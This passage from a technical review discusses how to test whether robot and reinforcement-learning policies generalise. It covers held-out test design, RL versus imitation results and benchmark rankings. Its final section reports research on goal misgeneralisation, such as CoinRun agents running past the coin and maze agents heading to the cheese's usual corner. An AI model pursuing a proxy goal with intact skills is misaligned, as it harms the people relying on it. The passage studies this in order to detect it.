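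A team that chose between these versions by training success would pick full tuning, and a test in unseen scenes would seem to confirm the choice. Only a test with unseen objects would show that full tuning had made the policy worse at handling them.

Adjusting less of the network is unlikely to explain why OGPO generalised so much better. OGPO adjusted only the movement part, whereas filtered fine-tuning normally adjusted the whole network. But when filtered fine-tuning was also limited to the movement part, it still did slightly worse than the base policy.

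Training on many tasks did not always help. Korniak and colleagues also trained policies on up to 64 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, and tested them on 25 others. They tried only filtered fine-tuning and best-of-N, and neither improved performance on the unseen tasks. Filtered fine-tuning lost a substantial part of the base policy's ability, while best-of-N lost very little.

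The unseen LIBERO tasks often involve different layouts, movements and goals from the training tasks, so practice on one may help little with another. A simpler explanation for best-of-N is that it barely improved even on its 64 training tasks, so it had little improvement to carry over. Filtered fine-tuning improved on its training tasks but got worse on the unseen ones. Sixty-four tasks can therefore provide useful variety in one benchmark and too little in another, depending on how closely the test tasks are related to them.

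The study was also limited to simulation and to policies that started from π0.5. The researchers chose tasks at which the base policy already succeeded sometimes, so the results are weak evidence about skills that a robot has to learn from scratch. They also chose the learning rate for filtered fine-tuning partly by its success on unseen tasks, so those tasks were not completely held out. Filtered fine-tuning still did worse than the methods with a critic, so any advantage it gained from this choice would have made their measured lead smaller.

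### Reinforcement learning against imitation

A training score may also mean different things for policies that learned in different ways. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning for a simulated arm that had to put an object on a plate. Both policies started from OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. The imitation policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm, and adding more did not improve it. The other policy learned by trial and error with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

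The training conditions included 16 objects, 16 tabletops and random positions within a rectangle. The researchers then tested both policies in 15 changed conditions. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for nine of them.

| Condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Unseen tabletops | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Strong changing textures over the objects and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 |
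| Strong changing textures over the whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| Unseen objects | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Unseen receptacles instead of the plate | 61.5 | 75.0 |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| Object and plate outside the usual area | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 |

The policy trained with reinforcement learning did better than the other policy in all 15 changed conditions, by an average of 20.6 points. Liu and colleagues describe the two policies as comparable in training conditions, but in their detailed results the reinforcement learning policy was already 15.7 points ahead there, about three quarters of its average lead in the changed conditions. The study therefore does not show that policies with equal training success generalise differently.

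The extra lead comes mainly from the last three rows of the table, which concern positions and movement. Reinforcement learning was ahead by an average of 38.5 points in those three conditions. In the five conditions that changed only the scene's appearance, it was ahead by 12.4 points, slightly less than in training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the reinforcement learning policy had made mistakes during training and learned to recover from them. The planner's demonstrations used to train the imitation policy probably never showed a failed grasp or an object that had moved, and that policy often carried on after a failed grasp as if it had worked. Although both policies trained with the same objects and tabletops, the reinforcement learning policy's movements also covered a wider area and more gripper orientations. Demonstrations by people that included errors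 and corrections might have narrowed the difference.

When strong textures covered the objects and arm, reinforcement learning had a larger generalisation gap than imitation learning (30.8 points against 22.4) but still succeeded more often.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both kinds of training on the same benchmark. Their imitation policy succeeded 82% of the time in training conditions and 62% in the changed ones. Their reinforcement learning policy succeeded 92% and 77% of the time. These results support the main finding, but reinforcement learning's lead in changed conditions was 15 points, down from about 21 in the original study.

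Reinforcement learning's apparent advantage shrank mostly because the new imitation policy was better. Poyarkov and colleagues trained this policy on 2,000 demonstrations instead of 16,000 and stopped training much earlier, yet it beat the original in both training and changed conditions. The apparent advantage therefore depends partly on how carefully researchers tune the method they compare reinforcement learning with.

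### Ranking methods by their training scores

Researchers often use training scores to choose between methods. This requires only that the method that does better in training also does better elsewhere. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using five standard simulated control tasks. Three involve moving a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a running "half-cheetah", and the other two involve balancing one pole or two connected poles on a cart.

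The researchers compared seven variants of PPO, with changes such as a smaller network, a bonus for varied actions and training against deliberately harmful sensor noise. They tested the policies under four kinds of disturbance. In the first three, they added random errors to the sensor readings, the motor commands, or physical properties such as mass and friction, which could change at every step. In the fourth, the physical properties differed from those in training but stayed constant throughout an attempt.

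Each test used a series of increasing disturbance levels, σ₁ to σ_N, with equal steps of Δσ between them. The robustness score adds up the return, meaning the total reward per attempt, across these levels:

robustness = Δσ × [return at σ₁ + … + return at σ_N]

For each task and disturbance, Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlation between the variants' training returns and their robustness scores. A value near 1 would mean that the variants that did best in training were also the most robust, and a value near −1 would mean that they were the least robust.

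| Task | Sensor errors | Motor errors | Varying physics | Different physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| Hopper | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.95 | −0.84 | −0.05 | −0.48 |
| Single pole | −0.13 | −0.58 | −0.67 | −0.63 |
| Double pole | −0.03 | −0.73 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Eighteen of the 20 correlations are negative. Both exceptions are for the double pole, and one is practically zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that choosing an algorithm by its training return will often select the least robust one.

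The table gives good evidence that training return was a poor guide to robustness on these tasks, but less evidence that the best variant in training is generally the worst elsewhere. With only seven variants, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.75, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only three of the 20 values pass, two for the half-cheetah and one for the walker. The values in each row are also not independent, because they rely on the same seven training returns.

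During training on the walker task, return and robustness improved together at first, but robustness then began to fall while training return continued to rise. A team that saved the policy with the highest training return would have missed a more robust one from earlier in the run.

Comparing training scores is especially misleading when one method was trained under harder conditions. Zhao and colleagues trained some walkers with random errors in their motor commands, which reduced the average training return from 3,129 to 2,695. When they tested both groups with errors of the same size, the walkers trained with errors averaged 3,044 and the others 2,096.

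Harder training did not always help, however. Other walkers trained with a different mass, friction, gravity and wind in each attempt. In tests with the same amount of variation, their average score was 2,985, compared with 3,229 for walkers trained under constant conditions. The difference is small relative to the spread between results, but there is no sign that the extra variety helped.

Training scores were a better guide in CoinRun when the networks being compared had trained on the same number of levels. At all nine training-set sizes, the network that did better on training levels also did better on new ones, although the two were nearly tied at 100 levels. But training scores were misleading for choosing a training set. For the small network alone, the correlation between training and test scores across the nine sets was about −0.89, so higher training scores tended to go with lower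 test scores.

Poyarkov and colleagues' results also suggest that training scores are a useful guide to generalisation. Across the nine combinations of method and settings they report, all trained in the same conditions, the correlation between success in training conditions and average success in changed conditions is about 0.93. One reason these results differ from Zhao and colleagues' may be that Poyarkov and colleagues trained every policy with many objects, tabletops and positions, then tested it on variations of the same task. Zhao and colleagues trained their standard policies with constant physical properties and no added noise, then tested them with disturbances that were absent from training.

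Even with such a high correlation, the ranking of two policies could reverse for a particular kind of change. Poyarkov and colleagues trained one policy with PPO from their usual starting point, and another with PPO after it had first learned from demonstrations. After a million steps, the policy that began with demonstrations scored 87% in training conditions, against 75% for the other. With changes to positions and movement, it scored 51% against 67%. It did better than the other policy with changes to appearance and language, so its overall average was still higher, at 69% against 64%. The researchers suspect that learning from demonstrations had made its movements harder to change later. Each result comes from only one or two training runs, so the reversal needs repeating.

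A good ranking also gives little indication of how often any one policy will succeed. All nine combinations that Poyarkov and colleagues tested did worse in the changed conditions, by 11 to 20 percentage points. Full-length PPO was correctly identified as one of the best methods by its 92% success rate in training conditions, but its rate fell to 77% in the changed conditions.

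## Choosing situations that are really new

The same policy can do well in unfamiliar rooms and badly with unfamiliar bottles, so testers have to choose new situations carefully. They need a record of what the policy has already encountered and a reason for each change they make.

### Listing what can vary

A task like picking up a cup can vary in six ways: appearance, object, layout, instruction, physical properties such as weight and friction, and the robot. According to *X2Real* (2026), which introduces a simulation benchmark, tests of general-purpose robot policies must go beyond the objects, environments, instructions, task configurations and robot bodies used in training.

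Suppose the engineers in the cup example widen their training. The arm now practises with eight cups, four white and four blue. All have handles and weigh between 200 and 350 grams. The arm practises on a dark table and a light one, but the blue cups appear only on the dark table. Each cup starts at a random point in a 30 cm square. The lamp, the camera position, the instruction ("pick up the cup") and the robot never change.

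The testers can use this record to create a new situation. They can choose a value that training left out, such as a red cup, or combine familiar values that never occurred together, such as a blue cup on the light table. They can also take anything measurable beyond its trained range, for example with a cup that weighs 450 grams. Weight is easy to overlook because it does not show in the camera image.

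A good set of test situations includes some that change several factors together, as well as some that change only one. Changing one factor at a time shows which changes cause trouble, but an unfamiliar kitchen changes the cup, the table and the lighting all at once. A policy might cope with a red cup or dim light alone, yet fail with both. If each of the six factors has one usual value and two new ones, there are 12 ways to change a single factor, 60 ways to change two, and 728 new situations altogether, which is too many to try on a physical robot.

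A hand-picked list of test situations helps testers find a policy's weaknesses, but the average score on it is not the success rate a user will see. To estimate that rate for a robot that will work in a canteen, testers need to draw cups, tables and lighting at random from the canteen.

### Inside and outside the trained range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave exact definitions for factors that testers can measure. They built three versions of six simulated control tasks, changing only the physics. The fixed version always uses the default values. The random version draws new values for every attempt from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version draws them from the bands just outside that range. For the half-cheetah, the values were:

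| Property | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 0.7, or 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

Let S(A → B) be the success rate after training on version A and testing on version B. Packer and colleagues then define three scores:

default = S(fixed → fixed)

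interpolation = S(random → random)

extrapolation = ∛[S(fixed → random) × S(fixed → extreme) × S(random → extreme)]

The default score measures success on the practised task, the interpolation score measures success with new values from the trained range, and the extrapolation score measures success with values from outside the training conditions. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO scored 78.2% on default, 70.6% on interpolation and 48.4% on extrapolation. On the hopper, its scores were 85.5%, 39.7% and 10.4%.

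The choice of region can also change which algorithm looks better. Packer and colleagues tested a variant of PPO that learns mainly from the attempts with the lowest reward, which should make it more robust. It scored higher than A2C, another standard algorithm, on interpolation (85.2% against 76.6%) but lower on extrapolation (59.3% against 63.7%). These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so they are only weak evidence of a reversal.

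The three scores describe an algorithm rather than a single policy, because the default and interpolation scores come from separately trained policies. Someone judging one frozen policy trained on the random version would need to see S(random → random) and S(random → extreme) separately. The second figure can't be read from the extrapolation score, which multiplies it with results from policies trained under a single set of conditions.

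The extreme version also leaves cases untested. It puts every property outside its usual range at once, so it does not show what happens when only the friction is unusual. If each of three properties can be low, normal or high, there are 27 combinations. The random version covers the one where all three are normal, and the extreme version covers the eight where none are, which leaves 18 untested. The size of the drop also depends on the ranges the testers choose. Packer and colleagues set theirs by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

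### What a change demands of the robot

Colours, shapes and instructions do not lie on a scale like friction. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, classify changes by what they alter for the policy. They start from a base task and call a change *visual* if it alters the initial camera images, *semantic* if it alters the instruction, and *behavioural* if an expert would have to move differently. A change can be more than one of these, which gives seven categories. Within them, the researchers distinguish 22 finer types, called axes. The cup task could supply an example for each category:

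| What changes | Axes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 4 | A red cup of a familiar shape |
| Instruction | 5 | "Pick up the thing people drink from" |
| Movement | 2 | A much heavier cup that looks the same |
| Image and movement | 5 | A wider cup |
| Instruction and movement | 4 | "Push the cup" |
| Image and instruction | 1 | A red cup and "pick up the red cup", after training with "pick up the white cup" |
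| All three | 1 | A bowl and "pick up the bowl" |

Gao and colleagues used the scheme to test three VLAs on a real robot. They took four base tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and made 55 changes covering 13 of the axes. The policies generally performed better under purely visual changes than under changes that required different movements, but changes of camera viewpoint were an exception. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) likewise reports that such policies are usually more sensitive to the camera viewpoint and to the starting positions of robot and objects than to lighting or background.

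Gao and colleagues also checked whether models that did well on one axis did well on others. The average correlation was 0.84 between purely visual axes, but only 0.02 between axes from different categories. A model's lead with new colours therefore said almost nothing about whether it would lead with new shapes. Performance on one purely semantic axis did not predict performance on another (−0.07), perhaps because understanding a typo and understanding "the orange object" are different abilities. These correlations are rough, because the main comparison included only three models, but they are a reason to test every category that matters to the user.

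Testers can find where a policy begins to fail by grading changes by their distance from the training conditions. For weight, the distance can be the number of grams beyond the trained range. For objects, the testers might move from a new colour to a new shape, and then to something that is not a cup. Distances on different factors are not comparable, since moving the camera by a few centimetres may do more harm than repainting the whole room. The testers should set the grades before they see the policy's results. If they label whatever it fails at as "far", the policy will seem to do well at every near distance.

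### What makes a good transfer task

Shanahan and colleagues set three requirements for a transfer task, which tests whether a learned ability carries over. An agent with the ability must be able to solve the task, the task should otherwise differ from the training tasks as much as possible, and it must control for other explanations of success.

They require the test to be very different from the training. If an agent had learned to find objects hidden in one style of container, they would find a test with another style unconvincing. They would rather train the agent on an altogether different task with hidden objects and then give it a standard animal experiment, in which the experimenter puts food in one of three containers and swaps them around. This standard is sensible for claims about understanding, but a canteen that needs a robot to lift cups has no reason to test whether it can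 find hidden food.

A test can also be too different from training. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) gives the example of testing a face-recognition system on classifying cats and dogs. The study used tasks from a 2019 competition that adapted animal experiments to a simulated arena. Developers received the arena and the full list of objects, but none of the 300 test tasks, so the tasks were unfamiliar but contained only objects that could have appeared in training.

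The competition's organisers had assumed that people could easily solve these tasks. To check, the researchers turned 40 of them into computer games for 52 children aged six to ten. The children beat the AI systems on most of the tests, but both did badly at using tools. A low AI score on the tool tasks is therefore weak evidence that the systems lack an ability that children have, since the virtual version may be hard to play. For the cup arm, an operator could try each test cup by remote control, using only the images the policy receives, to check for cups that no policy could pick up, such as a soup mug too wide for the gripper.

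Testers can control for other explanations of a policy's success by checking that a policy without the tested ability would fail. For example, a tall, light paper cup may be so easy to grab that an arm repeating one fixed movement would often lift it. To check this, testers can replay a movement recorded in training, with no camera input. If the replay lifts the cup as often as the policy does, the policy's success does not show that it can recognise a new cup.

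### Situations that only look new

An object that was absent from reinforcement learning may still have been in the pretraining data. A VLA is pretrained on large collections of images and robot recordings, which may well include common mugs. Gao and colleagues point out that novelty is hard to define relative to such large datasets, so they define each change relative to a base task for which they recorded demonstrations in the test scene.

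Whether earlier exposure matters depends on the claim. Testers can use ordinary mugs to estimate how often the arm will lift ordinary mugs, provided that the test mugs were not more common in the training data than the mugs the arm will handle in use. To show that the arm can handle shapes that were not in its training data, they need stronger precautions. They can search the pretraining data if it is public, or make odd-shaped cups after that data was collected.

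Simulated tests have a similar weakness when the training images come from the same simulator. They cannot show how well a policy would handle a different style of image, such as the picture from a real camera. They can still measure more than memorisation if they include new levels or objects. CoinRun's training and test levels had the same style of imagery, yet agents trained on more levels did much better on new ones. NVIDIA overstates the weakness of such tests when it argues, in a blog post promoting its own RoboLab benchmark, that strong performance shows only that the model has memorised the setup.

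A test set can also be new in only one respect. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study with up to 96 robots, tested its policies on two new robots but kept the five tasks that the fleet had practised. Robots of the same model differ slightly in hardware and calibration, so this is a useful test of transfer between them, but it is not evidence that the robot could package a different phone or assemble a different stool.

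### Giving the base policy the same test

The base policy may already succeed in many of the new situations, so testers need to give it the same test, as Korniak and colleagues did:

gain from practice = J(trained policy; D_new) − J(base policy; D_new)

Suppose practice raises the arm's success with the training cups from 30% to 95%, and the trained arm lifts red cups 60% of the time. We can't tell whether practice helped with red cups unless we also know how often the base policy lifted them. If its success rate was 55%, practice added only 5 points, but if it was 70%, practice lowered it by 10 points.

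The fleet study illustrates the point because its starting policies, which had already learned each task from human demonstrations and corrections, were tested in the same way. Fleet training raised the success rate from 98.3% to 99.2% for arranging flowers and from 60.0% to 97.5% for connecting and unplugging phone chargers. Although the final rates were similar, fleet training prevented only one failure in 120 attempts with the flowers, compared with 45 in 120 with the chargers.

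The comparison also partly addresses the pretraining problem. If the test mugs were in the pretraining data, both policies may benefit, so the difference between their scores is less distorted than either score alone. But practice may still restore a partly learned skill with familiar mugs more easily than it teaches a new one for unfamiliar shapes.

### Locking the set

Testers can spoil a held-out set by using its results while they are still developing the policy. If an engineer sees that the arm drops tumblers, trains it more and tests it on the same tumblers again, the tumblers have influenced the policy even though it never trained on them. The same happens when a team uses the held-out set to choose a checkpoint or a learning rate.

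The usual remedy is to make two sets of new situations, a development set and a final set. The engineers may use the development set as often as they like, but they use the final set only once, after freezing the policy. For physical tests, they can write down the positions and instructions in advance and lock the objects in a cupboard. Packer and colleagues used a simpler safeguard for their extreme version. They chose each algorithm's settings by its success on the version it had trained on, so the extreme results did not affect the settings for policies trained on the other two versions.

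In the fleet study, the researchers also used the two held-out robots to compare versions of their method. With 16 robots in training, for example, success at packaging phones was 86.7% when the robots received an updated policy every 500 training steps and 75.0% when they received one every 100. If the team chose its settings from such comparisons, the two robots were no longer fully held out. Choosing settings this way could probably explain only a small part of the final improvement on that task, from 79.2% to 98.3%.

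### Standard and randomised attempts in RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robot policies on 42 simulated tasks. The policies had learned from demonstrations, so the results don't cover reinforcement learning, but the same design would work for it. In 12 of the tasks, each policy made 25 attempts in standard scenes and 25 in scenes with randomised backgrounds, lighting, clutter and target objects. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give credit for partial progress.

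Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest standard score, 21.98, but scored only 1.57 in randomised scenes and fell to seventh place. Spatial Forcing rose from second place to first, although its score fell from 21.25 to 6.98. Reporting the standard and randomised scores separately shows this reversal, which an average would hide. But the randomised scenes changed several things at once, so the drop does not show whether the clutter, the lighting or the new objects caused it. Randomised scenes were also not entirely new to the policies, because the training data included 100 demonstrations of simple pick-and-place movements in such scenes.

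RoboDojo's overall ranking averages five categories of task, and here Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA comes first.

| Category | Tasks | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | Spatial Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | 11.77 | 14.12 |
| Precision | 8 | 13.81 | 17.33 |
| Long tasks | 8 | 25.74 | 23.26 |
| Memory | 6 | 13.37 | 5.43 |
| Open | 8 | 0.65 | 1.78 |
| Average of categories | 42 | 13.07 | 12.38 |

The lead depends on the mix of tasks. If every task counted equally, the averages would be almost the same, at 12.93 and 12.88. Without the memory tasks, Spatial Forcing would lead by 14.12 to 12.99. On these figures, Spatial Forcing would be the better choice for a robot that never has to remember anything, even though it is in second place overall.

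GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, later held first place briefly. The website Understanding Robots found that it did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. The site said that even a couple more tasks it was weak at might have put another model first. RoboDojo has since separated general-purpose models from specialised robot models on its leaderboard. Testers can avoid arguments about the mix of tasks by deciding in advance to weight each kind of situation by how often it will occur in use.

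The open category comes closest to what Shanahan and colleagues want. Its eight tasks are not in the training data, but the skills they require appear there in other contexts. The best of the 30 policies scored 1.98. Expert operators controlling the simulated robot scored 85.13, so the tasks are solvable. Chen and colleagues also use hidden layouts to test each policy submitted to their official leaderboard, in case its developers tuned it to the public ones.

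### A plan for the cup-picking arm

A full plan for the arm that trained with eight cups on two tables might look like this. Each row is one cell of the plan, and everything not listed in the row stays as it was in training.

| Cell | Situations | Claim that a high success rate would support |
|---|---|---|
| Practised task | Trained cups at new random points in the square | The finished policy can do what it practised |
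| New combination | Blue cups on the light table | It can handle a familiar cup on a familiar table when the pairing is new |
| New colours | Red and patterned cups of the trained shapes | It does not need the cup to be white or blue |
| New shapes | Tumblers, wide mugs and cups without handles | It can adjust its grip to shapes like these |
| New weights | Copies of the trained cups weighing 100 to 200 or 350 to 500 grams | It can handle weights somewhat outside the trained range |
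| New positions | A 10 cm band around the trained square | It can reach somewhat beyond the area where it practised |
| New camera position | The camera 5 cm to one side | It will tolerate a small error in mounting the camera |
| New wording | "Lift the mug" | It can follow this instruction as well as the original |
| New robot | Another arm of the same model | Other arms of this model can do the practised task |
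| Canteen | Cups, tables and lighting drawn at random from the canteen | It will succeed about this often in that canteen |

The engineers write the plan before training and buy separate cups for development. An operator drives the arm by remote control to check that it can lift every cup in the final set. After the engineers freeze the policy, they test it and the base policy on every cell, using the same list of starting positions for both.

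The engineers then look at the result in each cell separately. If the arm does well with new colours but badly with new shapes, they can recommend it for a café whose cups vary only in colour. If it does badly only in the canteen, the cause may be a combination missing from the other cells, such as a wide mug under a dim lamp. Good results in the canteen would support using the arm there even if it failed with 500-gram cups, as long as the canteen has none. They would not justify using it in a hospital with different cups and trays.

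Several cells, such as the new robot and the new wording, contain only one new value. The engineers can strengthen them by adding more arms and wordings.

Once the developers have tested the policy on the final set of cups, they will probably use the results to improve the arm. Those cups then become part of the development set, so the next version of the policy needs to be tested on new ones.

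## Telling a missing skill from a wrong goal

Before engineers retrain an arm that fails with new cups, they need to know why it fails. Suppose the arm trained with one white cup, and its success rate falls from 95% to 40% when it is given a blue cup of a different shape with a white salt shaker nearby. In some failed attempts, the arm may reach for the cup and let it slip because it has not learned to grip that shape. In others, it may pass over the cup and pick up the salt shaker perfectly. Both count as failures in the success rate. Practice with more shapes would help with the slipping, but if the arm has learned to pick up white things, a better grip would only make it pick up the wrong object more reliably. It would need training in which some white things earn no reward.

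Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the second kind of failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the goal that earned the reward. This can happen even when the reward is correct. A policy with the wrong goal earns little reward in the new situation, whereas a policy trained with a faulty classifier that accepts failed attempts can earn a high reward for bad behaviour.

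Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a missing skill, because a capable system can use its abilities to cause very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents. A clumsy kitchen robot may break a cup, but one that is good at clearing away small white objects may also throw out someone's tablets.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, the platform game from the earlier comparison of training-set sizes. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the team tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of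 the level.

The agents still collected some coins by accident, because a coin often lies on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with the same amount of training. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper reports that the trained agent ran past the coin, and suggests that its small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% might think the agent was mediocre at collecting coins and give it more of the same training.

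Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the real coin less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on their route.

Testing on new levels alone would not have exposed the problem. When Cobbe and colleagues tested their agents on unfamiliar levels, the coin was still at the far right, so an agent that ran right would have scored as well as one that looked for the coin.

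### Why more training attempts would not help

In the original training levels, an agent gets the coin if and only if it reaches the end. For any policy, therefore,

J_coin(policy; D_training) = J_end(policy; D_training)

where J_coin is the rate of getting the coin and J_end is the rate of reaching the end. The two rates stay equal however many attempts the agent makes. An agent that heads for the coin and an equally skilled one that heads for the end will therefore have the same success rate in training, just like the white-patch arm and the rim-finder.

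The learning algorithm has the same problem, since both goals earn the same reward. Which goal the policy learns depends on what is easiest for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect the policy to follow cues that are simpler to detect than the real goal or that give more frequent feedback.

A little variety in the training levels can change this. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went to the coin much more often in the test, and randomising a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

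Even with these extra levels, the overall training count would barely distinguish the two goals. Suppose an agent that runs right never dies and hits a moved coin by accident 55.5% of the time. With moved coins in 2% of levels, its training success rate would be

0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 55.5% ≈ 99.1%

An equally skilled agent that headed for the coin would score 100%, which is less than one percentage point higher overall but 44.5 points higher in the levels with moved coins. Anyone reading a training record should therefore ask for a separate count of the situations in which the cues the policy is likely to follow point to different actions.

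A little variety in training does not always prevent a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. The team then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in increasingly large regions around that corner. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using its usual location as a cue until the region was quite large.

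### Rooks, apes and traps

Animal researchers had already faced this problem with the trap-tube task, in which an animal uses a stick to get food past a trap. An animal that succeeds may have learned what the trap does, or only where to put the stick. Early experimenters tried to tell which by turning the tube upside down, so that the trap was harmlessly on top, and checking whether the animal still avoided it.

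*Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes* (Martin-Ordas and Call, 2009) explains why the results were hard to interpret. An animal that keeps avoiding a harmless trap makes no mistake, since it still gets the food. An animal that stops avoiding the trap may simply be treating the inverted tube as a different problem.

Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, improved the test by giving each tube two traps, only one of which worked, so a bird now lost the food if it chose wrongly. Seven of eight rooks learned the first version, and all seven succeeded when the experimenters changed the stimuli. But as Martin-Ordas and Call point out, these versions shared visible features, such as black discs, so a bird could have succeeded by learning to avoid the discs. Seed and colleagues therefore added two tasks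 that had no visual cue in common. Six of the seven birds failed them, and one female solved both.

This result adds an important detail to the case that Shanahan and colleagues cite in support of transfer tests. If the experimenters had stopped after the first change, it would have seemed that all seven birds had learned more than a visual cue. Once the common cue was gone, only one bird gave good evidence that it had.

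The six failures are also ambiguous because the final tasks introduced new parts, and Martin-Ordas and Call warn that novelty alone can lower an animal's performance. They tested eight apes that had already solved a trap-tube task, using a tube that looked the same but had no hole leading into the trap. Four responded to whether there was a hole. The other four lost nothing by avoiding a trap that did not work, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about what they had learned.

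These experiments suggest that a test for a robot should make the wrong cue lead to a visibly different result, remove every other cue that could explain success, and change as little else as possible.

### Pulling the cues apart

Testers can start by listing everything that always accompanied success in training. For the arm with one white cup, the list would include the cup's colour, its shape, its position on the table and its contrast with the dark surface. The testers then build situations in which these cues point to different objects or places, and record what the arm reaches toward as well as whether it succeeds.

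In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. Neither choice contradicted the training, because the goal had always been both yellow and a line. Going to the gem counts as misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

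The list should also include intermediate steps. In a game with keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which took one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Counting opened chests could fail to reveal this detour if the agent had time to finish.

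For the cup-picking arm, a useful test would put a blue cup and a white salt shaker on the table together. The testers should swap their positions between attempts, in case the arm favours one side. They also need attempts with the blue cup alone, to check whether the arm can lift it.

| Cup and shaker together | Blue cup alone | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts the cup | Lifts it | The arm does not need the cup to be white |
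| Lifts the shaker | Lifts it | It can lift a blue cup but goes for white objects first |
| Lifts the shaker | Does not reach for it | It reaches only for white objects |
| Reaches for the cup and drops it | Drops it | It finds the cup but cannot grip it |

All but the first row would count as failures in the test with both objects, and only the last shows a missing skill.

### Testing whether the instruction matters

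Testers of a VLA also need to separate the instruction from the other cues. The plan for the cup-picking arm included attempts with the new wording "Lift the mug". An arm that ignored the instruction would pass this test, because it has only practised lifting the cup in front of it. If the scene already makes the task obvious, high success with reworded instructions, which Liu and colleagues report for reinforcement learning, is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses the instruction.

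A better test would put a cup and a spoon on the table, then alternate between "pick up the cup" and "pick up the spoon" with everything else unchanged. If the arm lifts the cup both times, the instruction is not affecting which object it chooses. If the arm reaches for the spoon when asked but drops it, the policy has used the instruction but lacks the skill to grip the spoon. A success count would not distinguish these two results.

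The test in *RoboScape-R* that swapped the target dishes of the lemon and the peach could provide the same information. If the policy placed the lemon neatly on the plate, as in training, that would suggest it was repeating what it had practised, while dropping the lemon beside the bowl would suggest trouble with the movement.

A policy can also learn to follow the background instead of the instruction. If an arm always picked up cups from a dark table and plates from a light one during training, it could learn to choose the object by the table's colour. To check for this, testers would need to put a cup and a plate together on each table and instruct the arm to pick up each one in turn.

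### Predicting the choice from the training history

The cue a policy follows may depend on what it learned before its latest task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this with 298 agents in small simulated mazes. Each agent trained to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some trained on one object and others on two in succession, with three million steps of PPO per object. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

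After training, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, such as a blue cross and a red ring. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had trained to reach. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. In this study, an agent's preference means these frequencies.

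Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. The yellow gem result was the opposite, so testers cannot assume that agents always favour the same kind of cue. Even within this study, an agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

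Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still tended to go for blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects had the same colour, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that colour and taught it much less about the new shape.

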